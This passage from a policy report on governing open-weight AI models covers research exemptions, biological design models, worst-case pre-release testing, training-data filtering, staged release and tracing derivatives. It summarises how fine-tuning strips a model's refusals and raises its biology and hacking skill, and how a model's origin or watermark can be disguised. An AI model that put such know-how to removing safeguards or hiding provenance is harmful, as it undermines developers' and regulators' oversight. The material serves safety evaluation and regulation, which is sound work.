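The university's exemption doesn't pass to the company, whose purpose is commercial. The company must follow the Act's rules for whatever its product does, which are strict for a medical device and almost absent for a spam filter.

The one-third rule for modifications determines whether the company also has duties for the underlying model. If the university never disclosed its training compute, the company instead compares its own with one-third of 10^23 FLOP. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 800 billion tokens, or 800 times what the hospital in the earlier example used.

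The company will therefore usually have no obligations for the model itself, and the university may have none either. A general-purpose model could reach thousands of customers without anyone being required to publish a summary of its training data. A regulator could close this gap by making the first company to reach a large number of users responsible for the missing documents and a basic safety test. That company earns money from the model and knows how its customers use it.

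### A laboratory calls its model a "research preview"

When a commercial laboratory publishes the weights of a capable general model, calling the release a research preview shouldn't do much to exempt the model. The laboratory knows that people will use it for programming, customer service and anything else it does well, so science is hardly its sole purpose. If the laboratory wants feedback for its next product, that is product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the model is on the market.

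Offering the preview free of charge doesn't change this, since a free release can still be commercial. If the laboratory collects users' personal data as a condition of access, the model counts as monetised under the Commission's guidelines and also loses the open-source exemption.

Some very large models are research artifacts. If such a model is above the EU's upper threshold, the Hugging Face guide suggests that the developer try to persuade the Commission that it poses no systemic risk. This is better than relying on a "research" label, because the developer has to produce evidence about what the model can do. Developers of open-weight models should make that case before publishing the weights.

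### What researchers do with open weights

Strict rules for research models would hinder research, and the best evidence of what researchers could lose comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) searched for well-cited papers that mentioned any of eight families of open language models in the title or abstract. They reviewed about 550 papers and found 258 that needed access to the weights, or 242 without duplicates. The papers dated from 2019 to 2024.

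Many papers used the weights in several ways:

| Use of the weights | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued training on large general datasets | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at 137 papers that used closed models. In nearly all of them, researchers only sent prompts and studied the answers. The team had to search specifically for examples of fine-tuning a closed model, and found eight papers. Closed services can also change without notice. During the study, OpenAI cut the amount of data that customers could upload for fine-tuning from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

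Some of the work is directly relevant to safety. A team in Singapore found layers in two open models that were critical to safety, then edited those layers to make the models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards.

These percentages cover only papers that Miller and colleagues selected for needing the weights, so they don't show how much of all AI research depends on open models. The study also didn't measure the burden of regulation. As a rough estimate, if each of the 174 papers with fine-tuning led to a published model, and a regulator needed two weeks of staff time to assess each one, the assessments would take almost seven years of one person's work for a small sample of highly cited papers.

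The study also shows a weakness in exempting only universities. Educational institutions contributed to 87 per cent of the papers, but companies contributed to half, and about 35 per cent were joint work. A rule that exempts the university but not its industrial partner would leave many projects only partly exempt. The models came mostly from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, so a heavy burden on commercial releases would also affect academic research.

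### Biological design models

A generous exemption would carry little risk for most of these papers. Biological design models are a harder case. Developers train them on DNA or protein sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a sequence behaves or to propose new ones, for instance for medicines or industrial enzymes. The developers are often academics with a sincere scientific purpose who routinely publish the weights, but a few of these models could help someone do serious harm.

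Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released openly in 2025, shows how such a model can avoid every test at once. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The DNA model's training compute is less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold and about one forty-fifth of the American one. It is well above the EU's lower threshold, but the model probably isn't a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a model trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems doesn't count as one even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model of DNA seems similar. The research exemption might then cover any remaining obligations. Many other biological models are much smaller.

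The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites surveys of these tools. One found that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Another found safeguards in only 3 per cent of 375 tools. Many of the 375 presumably need no safeguards, so the overlap between high misuse potential and full openness is more worrying than the 3 per cent figure. Even so, an attacker would need other things besides a capable tool, such as laboratory skill.

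One proposed safeguard is to leave the most dangerous data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This lets a developer publish the weights and still limit what the model can do, and it doesn't depend on a filter that users can switch off. But it makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses for good reasons. Someone who has the missing data can also train the model on it later, so the protection is stronger when that data is hard to get.

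The main alternative is managed access, in which the developer keeps the weights on a controlled server and lets vetted researchers use them there. CSET's findings suggest how to design such a service, although they come from language models. Of the eight kinds of use that Miller and colleagues identified, five required the weights and two mostly did, so a service that only answered prompts would be a poor substitute. A better service would let researchers run their own code on the server to fine-tune and examine the model without taking a copy. Miller and colleagues note that closed developers could in theory offer much deeper access but hold back partly to protect their intellectual property. A publicly funded institute would have less reason to limit access.

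With managed access, someone would still have to pay for the server and vet the applicants. A researcher at a little-known university might wait months for permission that a colleague at Stanford gets in a week. Managed access makes sense for the few models with dangerous abilities, but it would be a bad default for biology as a whole.

### Purpose or capability

People who would exempt models by purpose can point out that researchers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. A rule based on capability alone could require a doctoral student to finish a safety assessment before running the experiment that would inform it. Purpose is also easy to establish early, from a grant application or research plan, and most scientific models never hurt anyone.

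The developer's purpose does not constrain anyone who downloads the weights. A model that a professor built to study viruses is equally useful to someone with worse intentions. Purpose is also easy to misstate, as the research preview shows. Advocates of a capability test would say that the student's experiment can go ahead, since the danger comes from publication, not from training on a university's own machines.

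Defenders of the purpose exemption have a good argument against testing every small model thoroughly. Capability tests are expensive, and few specialists can judge a biological model. If every small model had to pass such a test before release, many academics would stop publishing weights, and other scientists could no longer check their results. This is not an argument against a short screening, which would cost far less.

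Purpose is a sensible test for exemption while a model stays under a laboratory's control, much as chemicals law sets lighter rules for small quantities under controlled conditions. Before the weights become public, the test should be capability. For most research models, the developer could fill in a one-page form about what the model was trained on and what it is good at, with no further duties unless an answer raises concern. A model that designs enzymes for washing powder would be cleared in an afternoon. If specialists concluded that a model could give real help to someone working with dangerous pathogens, its weights should stay on a controlled server, even if a doctoral student trained it for a thesis.

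## Testing a model before its weights are released

If testing misses a flaw, a company that hosts its model can correct it for everyone once users report it, but a developer that has published the weights can't. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their safety rules, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

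The last check before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. It also has to cover more, because the developer is in effect releasing every version that other people could make from the weights. A regulator worried about misuse should focus mainly on how dangerous the worst of those versions would be.

### Why a test of the released version is not enough

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. One of the paper's own results shows that this count can mislead. On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. A regulator who saw only that score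 might have thought the model had no useful knowledge. After the OpenAI team trained the refusals away and gave the model extra practice in biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent.

Frequent refusals can also stop testers from measuring what a model can do. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Those refusals are useful as long as Anthropic controls the model. If Anthropic ever published the weights, the most important question would be how well the model can hack, which the unfinished test didn't establish.

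For this reason, Tse and colleagues want auditors of open-weight models to have full access to the weights. They say ordinary questioning gives only a minimum estimate of how badly a model could behave, and testers can get closer to the maximum by altering the model. They also cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them is wider for larger models. Refusal counts are therefore least informative for these larger models, which worry regulators most.

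No developer can test every possible change to a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, so testers must assume how much skill and money that party has. Someone who could build an equally capable model from scratch wouldn't need the published weights, so the useful case to test is an attacker who can alter the model but could not have built it.

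### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker of this kind, with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They made one version that almost never refused requests and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all the versions private.

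The team compared them with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The biology tests also included three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The released version | Much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better on the hardest challenges, but within the margin of error |
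| o3 | One point better on one of four in-house tests and worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Worse on the hacking challenges; both scored zero in simulated networks without hints |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, mostly by small margins | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better on long written answers, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No comparison |

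An internal safety group at OpenAI reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High. The group judged that the release might add a little to what people could already do in biology, and OpenAI published the weights.

The study has weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't alter the rival open-weight models as they altered gpt-oss, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have understated what gpt-oss could do, because their training sets were small, their software tools were basic, and they did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error of several percentage points.

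Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. This is broadly right, although outsiders had some influence on the study. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations.

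The review was limited, though. METR could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft, but METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

A more serious problem is that nobody outside OpenAI could check its danger thresholds. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed its biology thresholds in advance, but shared neither the thresholds nor its reasoning. An outsider could see that altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to High. METR suggests that developers share their thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. A regulator should insist on this, because otherwise a developer can move the threshold after seeing the score.

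METR also notes that the study left out better-funded modifiers. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes and then publish the result. An attacker who started from that version would need much less money to make it dangerous.

The findings are now out of date. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology, so a developer in December 2026 can't point to the zero scores of 2025 as evidence that open-weight models are harmless. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Their method is still relevant, and Tse and colleagues now describe a worst-case test as a necessary step before an open release.

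### How few developers follow suit

According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models with capabilities similar to those of gpt-oss within weeks of its release, but did not present comparable evaluations. The companies may have had good reasons to think their models were safe, but outsiders had to trust their judgment.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and overlook the risks that open release introduces. It proposes practices it calls "proportional evaluation" and reports how far developers already follow them. Of 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026, only one met all four of the practices labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

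The review shows that a regulator can't assume somebody has already tested a new open-weight model for the risks of open release. A regulator that wants this evidence will have to ask for it or produce it. The 36 families weren't necessarily dangerous, because a weak model may need little testing. Some developers may also have run tests they never published, though a regulator can hardly take those into account.

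### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A worst-case test can reveal a danger but not remove it. Developers can't rely on today's defences against tampering either, says Saad Hossain, who led a 2026 study of those defences, in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

Evo 2's developers instead left dangerous data out of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data stripped of text related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small language model then read the flagged documents to keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this second step so that fewer dangerous documents would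 slip through, and it removed about 8 per cent of the main training documents. The filtering needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics and did as well as before on unrelated tests. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models substantially resisted learning the removed topics through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

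This is a large improvement, but the attack was still small. By the usual rule of thumb, its computing was:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 chip could do that in about nine hours, and the attacker in OpenAI's study could use far more computing time. The models were also small. Training each one on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's lower threshold, so the experiment can't show whether filtering works equally well for frontier models.

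O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can use a dangerous fact it never learned in training if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. More filtering would not fix this. None of the defences they tried withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied information.

Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. When Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering can protect a model durably if it removes a whole scientific field, but not if it removes only a niche topic or examples of bad behaviour. Casper and O'Brien worked on both this assessment and the original experiment, and to their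 credit they report the failure at OpenAI prominently. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Developers also have to filter training data early. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A regulator that first asks about training data a month before release will therefore get an explanation at best. In the EU, a better time to ask would be when the developer notifies the European Commission that a model will reach the upper compute threshold.

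### Staged release and GLM-5.3

Releasing a model in stages also lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while the weights are still private. Z.AI did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion parameters and strong hacking capabilities. The company first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered wider access on its own servers, and then published the weights under a licence with very few restrictions.

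The safety evaluation with the security partners took two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.AI published the model's scores on two tests of hacking skill. Z.AI's restrictions ended when it published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art. He isn't neutral, since OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but the difference he was reacting to is real.

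Two weeks is enough to find obvious dangers and perhaps to warn a few software companies, but it is short for anything else. NTIA, a US government agency that reported on open weights in 2024, noted that serious research into how a model affects society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. At the end of October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Z.AI's partners may already have known about this ability, but if they didn't, the discovery came about two months too late to affect the release.

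Stages would be more useful if each one ended when the developer met a condition, rather than simply after a set time. For a model like GLM-5.3, a regulator could ask the developer to hold the weights until it has completed a worst-case test and the makers of widely used software have had time to prepare. The worst-case test would have to be done separately, because partners who reach a model through the developer's servers normally see only the version the developer chooses to serve, and criminals will not be limited to that version.

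### Who should have to run a worst-case test

Worst-case tests are expensive and can delay a release, so a regulator has to decide who must run them. EU law gives it a test for this, the principle of proportionality, which is binding on regulators. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, set out its three steps:

- A measure is **suitable** if it serves the purpose of the law, achieves at least a minimum of what it is meant to achieve, and the regulator applies it consistently.
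- It is **necessary** if no less restrictive measure would work equally well.
- It is **balanced** if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

The burden of testing includes computing costs, the developer's work, and any disruption to the developer's infrastructure or deployment, according to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*. Irregular's chief executive co-authored the paper that this document summarizes.

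Suppose a regulator demands a worst-case test that costs $2 million, in line with the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker. The regulator first demands it from a large company that has spent $200 million on a near-frontier model and wants to publish the weights.

The demand for a test is suitable if the test measures what an altered version could do and a bad result can stop the release. The regulator must also ask the same of similar companies. If it let a rival publish an equally capable model untested, the first company could reasonably complain that the test protected nobody. The demand is probably necessary too. Counting refusals would be much cheaper but would miss the main danger, and a comparison with older open-weight models would reveal little about a model more capable than all of them. But the regulator should accept an equally good test if a government institute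 had already run one. The demand also looks balanced, since the company would pay 1 per cent of what it spent on the model and perhaps wait a few weeks, while nobody could reverse the possible harm.

Suppose the regulator sends the same demand to a five-person laboratory with an annual budget of $1 million, whose small general-purpose model is two years behind the frontier. The test might still count as suitable, because it would measure the same risk. But it isn't necessary, because the laboratory could instead run a few standard capability tests and compare its model with a stronger open-weight model that has already been through a worst-case test. If the stronger model adds little risk, the weaker one is unlikely to add more. The demand isn't balanced either, because the laboratory would have to spend two years' income to confirm something the regulator could already be fairly sure of.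 The laboratory would probably give up on publishing the model.

Most developers fall somewhere between these two, and the law gives them less guidance. Mougán and colleagues say that regulators have some discretion when a decision requires a complex, case-by-case assessment of the evidence. They also warn that, without agreed methods for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate, regulators could demand too much or too little.

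A cheap screening before the expensive test would make many of these decisions easier. If a regulator required the $2 million test for all 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed, it would cost $74 million. If the regulator first required a $20,000 screening of each family, and 30 passed, the total would be about $15 million. These prices are illustrative, but the saving would be large as long as the screening was cheap and cleared most models.

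The screening has to cover more than general ability, because a small laboratory's model can be far behind the frontier overall but close to it in one dangerous field. If the five people had fine-tuned a frontier model, the original developer's worst-case test should already cover most of the changes they could have made. If they had trained their own model on virus genomes, there might be no stronger model to compare it with, and the regulator would need a biologist to examine their model before the weights went online.

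## Tracing models and their modified versions

Once a model's weights are online, other people start modifying them. If someone later finds a flaw in the original, a regulator needs to know which versions inherited it and who publishes them. The regulator would have to start with the information hosting platforms display, which is plentiful but easy to misread.

### Millions of repositories, few of them popular

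Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder that holds the weights and a descriptive page called a model card. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories there on 28 February 2026. The number grew from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report by the platform. That is more than 2,000 new repositories a day. Other platforms, such as ModelScope in China, host additional models.

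Many repositories do not contain a distinct model. Wu and colleagues set aside about half of the repositories they checked for size because they were smaller than 300 mebibytes, and small repositories often contain no model files. Many others hold a compressed copy of a model that already has its own page.

The best evidence on derivatives comes from *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Peking University. The team examined 2,142,823 repositories in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a parent model and its derivative. Because a merged model has a link to each of its parents, at most 48 per cent of the repositories had a parent that the team could identify from public information. The true share of derivatives could be higher, because some publishers don't name a parent.

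Counts also depend on how people define a derivative. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged with the name. Its August report gave 151,448, as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that same month, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes re-uploads in formats for home computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. If a regulator used "derivative" in a rule without defining it, its estimate of how many models the rule covered could be off by a factor of two.

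People published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. If officials spent one hour on each, this family alone would occupy about 25 of them working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Fortunately, hardly anyone downloads most of these models. The AI Wire reports that 1.5 per cent of all repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, while 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found from the platform's internal logs up to August 2025 that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face's March report attributes the same 49.6 per cent to 200 models, which looks like a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues built their sample from the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, and these lists contained 2,875 different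 models.

This concentration helps a regulator less than it could, because the most popular models are generally not the dangerous ones. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers so that software can search them by meaning, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. A regulator that examined models in order of downloads would review many search tools before it reached a model with serious hacking skills.

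### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a particular file from a repository, usually the small settings file config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, this includes requests for information about the file rather than its contents. A program that checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore raise the count without downloading the model again.

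Automated testing raises download counts further. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, an old model that few people use. Because of such traffic, they preferred to count only downloads from a model's first year.

Other habits lower the count. A company may download a model once, keep it in a shared cache and copy it to a thousand machines. Mirrors on other sites keep their own figures. The count may also miss people who fetch the weights without the marker file, according to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*

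Compression can make a model small enough to run on a laptop. Volunteers often do this work instead of the developer, and downloads of their copies are counted on their pages rather than the developer's. The AI Wire reports that Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a common format for home computers. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had the most downloads of any publisher among models created in the year to August 2025. Its share was 16.4 per cent, compared with DeepSeek's 9.6 per cent.

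Download counts can be a misleading measure of how many people a model reaches, as a hypothetical example shows. Model A has a million downloads over 30 days, but 900,000 of them come from 200 test machines that each load the model 150 times a day. The other 100,000 come from people who each download it once. Model B has 50,000 downloads, each by a different person. One of those people works for an inference provider that offers the model to 500,000 customers, and another publishes a compressed copy that 300,000 people download from a different page. Model B therefore reaches about 850,000 people. A regulator that reviewed every model with more than 500,000 downloads would review model A but not model B.

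Better counting would fix only half of this problem. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. If each test machine counts as one user, their method would cut model A's total to 106,000 but leave model B's at 50,000. Outsiders can't easily repeat this correction, because Hugging Face's standard figures include repeat downloads by the same user, and it sells anonymised logs of individual requests as an extra to publishers on its Enterprise Plus plan. A regulator should ask the platform for corrected counts and add up the downloads of a model's known copies.

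Likes are no substitute for download counts, because the two had a correlation of only 0.36 among the 66,909 models that Wu and colleagues analysed. Some developers get better information by making people apply for access before they download, a practice that *When Models Meet Users* (2026) describes. The developer then has a list of names, but it doesn't include anyone who got a copy from an approved user.

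### Reading the parent from the model page

The easiest way to find a model's parent is to read the model's page. A publisher on Hugging Face can name the parent in a tag, and anyone can collect these tags without downloading the weights. Xu and colleagues wrote software that collected the tags and also looked for parents in model card text and model names.

To measure the software's errors, the team had GPT-5 judge a sample of 417 repositories. After they weighted the sample to represent the whole platform, 94.2 per cent of the links the software reported matched GPT-5's, and the software found 93.8 per cent of the links GPT-5 had identified. It was less reliable for models without a parent, naming one in about 31 per cent of the cases where GPT-5 found none. A regulator using a similar tool would sometimes contact the wrong developer.

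These rates measure how well software interprets what publishers write, not whether publishers tell the truth. Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi. If Cursor had published the model's weights and used that announcement as the model card, the software and GPT-5 would probably have agreed, incorrectly, that the model had no parent.

A declaration also lasts only if whoever publishes a modified version writes it down again, because fine-tuning changes the weights but doesn't copy the model card.

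### How use restrictions disappear

Xu and colleagues measured what happens to licence restrictions on AI models when people have to keep restating them. They started with 1,916 original models whose licences forbade certain uses, such as surveillance or military work, and followed 133,812 of their descendants through up to ten steps of modification.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If every model shows the restriction at the start, then after *h* steps the share is roughly:

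share still showing a restriction ≈ 2^(−h / 1.31)

That gives 59 per cent after one step, 20 per cent after three and 7 per cent after five.

The team also checked whether public information was enough to work out which terms applied to each descendant. It was enough for 38 per cent of models after one step, about half at some of the next few steps, and only 9 per cent after seven. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon", because from there on the terms for at least 80 per cent of models cannot be determined from public evidence.

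Most direct derivatives already lack the necessary evidence, so oversight does not work well for six steps and then fail, as the term could suggest. Even the 38 per cent is an overestimate, because it includes models whose publishers declared a permissive licence although the parent's licence was restrictive. Since the early steps also contain the most models, a regulator would gain more by fixing the first step than by pursuing models seven steps away.

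Licence restrictions can also be lost when models are merged, though this is a smaller problem. When only some of the parent models had restrictions, 6.6 per cent of the merged models ended up with a permissive licence, compared with 4.5 per cent when all the parents had them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the models' ages might explain part of this gap.

For comparison, they looked at PyPI, the main library of Python software packages. Licence terms there also weakened over the first two steps but then roughly levelled off. A Python package lists the other packages it needs in a form that software can read, so the connection between them remains visible. The comparison is loose because the team measured a different kind of licence term on a different scale, but it suggests that openness alone doesn't cause the loss.

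A regulator might not mind losing these restrictions, since developers can hardly enforce them. But safety warnings, test results and the name of the parent model probably disappear in much the same way, because a publisher has to copy them by hand too. A hospital that downloads a third-generation derivative may never learn that the original developer warned against medical use.

### What the most popular model cards leave out

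One might expect better records for the models that many people use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| Item | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
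| An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses | 21.2% |

The content behind the 75.2 per cent figure was often thin. Many safety sections had only a general warning that the model might generate harmful content, and didn't describe how anyone had tested it or what went wrong. Publishers also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's answers.

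More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation. Wu and colleagues, who studied a much larger group, found that popular models had longer model cards with more code examples. Popular models seem to have better instructions for use, but not better information about their risks.

Some restrictions are lost before anyone makes a derivative. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that the model cards and licences don't refer to it, and Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the 500. Most of these Qwen models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence whose broad terms make it legally difficult to impose a separate list of forbidden uses. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen without seeing the policy can't be expected to pass it on.

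Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the models a release was built from, the source of its safety training and its behavior in tests. The card would mainly help honest publishers who don't know what to write, and there are probably many of them. It would do little to stop a publisher who wants to hide the parent model.

### Looking for evidence in the weights

When a publisher doesn't name the parent model, an investigator has to examine the model itself. The check that takes the least work is comparing hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a platform can find exact re-uploads quickly and with practically no false matches. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method can't find modified versions.

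Investigators can also find derivatives by comparing weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained from scratch by different teams end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and learned from similar text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. If two models have very similar weights, either one descends from the other or they have a common ancestor. The similarity doesn't show which model came first, though release dates often do.

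The investigator needs both sets of weights, which are easy to get for two public models but would require the company's cooperation for a product such as Composer 2. The resemblance generally survives ordinary fine-tuning and mild compression, but heavy retraining weakens it. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights to defeat a simple comparison. The method fails if a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model's weights are not derived from the other model's weights.

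False matches are a serious problem when a regulator searches a whole platform. Suppose a test wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 10,000. Comparing all 2.96 million repositories with 500 base models would take 1.48 billion comparisons and could produce about 148,000 false matches. If the regulator compared one suspicious model with the same 500, it would expect 0.05 false matches. Weight comparison is therefore much more useful for checking a model already under suspicion than for searching a platform. Before relying on a test, a regulator should ask for its error rates on an ordinary mix of uploads, including merged and compressed models, because results from a few well-known model families may understate those rates.

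### Fingerprints and watermarks

A behavioural fingerprint is a distinctive pattern in a model's answers. An investigator sends the same questions to the suspect model and its possible parents, then looks for unusually similar replies. This requires no access to the weights, so it can work on a commercial product. If Cursor had changed the label that revealed Composer 2's origin, a comparison of answers might still have linked it to Kimi.

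Ordinary fine-tuning often preserves some of a model's habits, but it can change others, and so can a company's system prompt. False matches are also hard to avoid, because developers train models on other models' answers. People who use a model can't tell whether its way of refusing requests came from its own developer or from an older system, which Chae and colleagues call the "hidden heritage problem." Similar answers are therefore evidence of influence, but not proof that someone copied the weights.

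A developer can strengthen the evidence by planting a fingerprint before release, for instance by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same reply. But further training can weaken the planted reply, and the developer has to reveal the phrase to anyone who checks for it. A regulator also can't add a fingerprint to copies people have already downloaded.

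Watermarks are hidden patterns that software can detect. Developers can put them in a model's outputs, for example by slightly favouring certain words, or train them into the weights. To look for an output watermark, an investigator needs a sample of text or images and usually the developer's detection tool. A strict detector gives few false alarms but needs more text, so it may miss the watermark in a short message.

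Watermarks are a weak way to trace open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own machines can skip the step that marks its outputs, and that fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove a mark built into the model. A surviving watermark can help link a text to a model, but a missing one doesn't show whether the model produced the text. Even a match doesn't show who holds the copy that produced the text.

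These methods can help check publishers' declarations but do not replace them. A regulator could do the checking with a small staff if it tested only a sample.

### What a compulsory register could add

Xu and colleagues simulated two ways of making declarations more complete. In one, the platform filled in missing licence terms by copying them from a model's ancestors. The seven-step limit didn't change if the platform did this for fewer than half of the models with missing terms. In many families, no model has terms to copy.

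In the other simulation, every model the rule reached had to have a declared licence, with a restrictive one as the default if no ancestor had any terms. When the rule reached 75 per cent of the models with missing information, the limit moved from seven steps to almost 20 on average, although the results ranged from 8 to more than 30. The simulation counts any declared licence as a solution, which is optimistic because a default licence may not be what the original developer intended. Still, it suggests that a rule requiring a licence for every model would work better than one that only copies existing licences.

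A compulsory register of models could apply this to safety information. An entry would name the immediate parent, the person to contact and the kind of modification, and would include the files' hashes and the result of a short test. Each publisher would need to know only its own parent, because the entries together would lead back to the original model. The main decision is who has to file:

| Models in the register | Approximate number | Main benefit | Main gap |
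|---|---|---|---|
| Every public model on Hugging Face | 2.96 million | An almost complete family tree, if publishers are honest | Private copies and other platforms |
| The most downloaded 1.5% | 44,000 | Contacts for nearly all downloads | New and very large models with few downloads |
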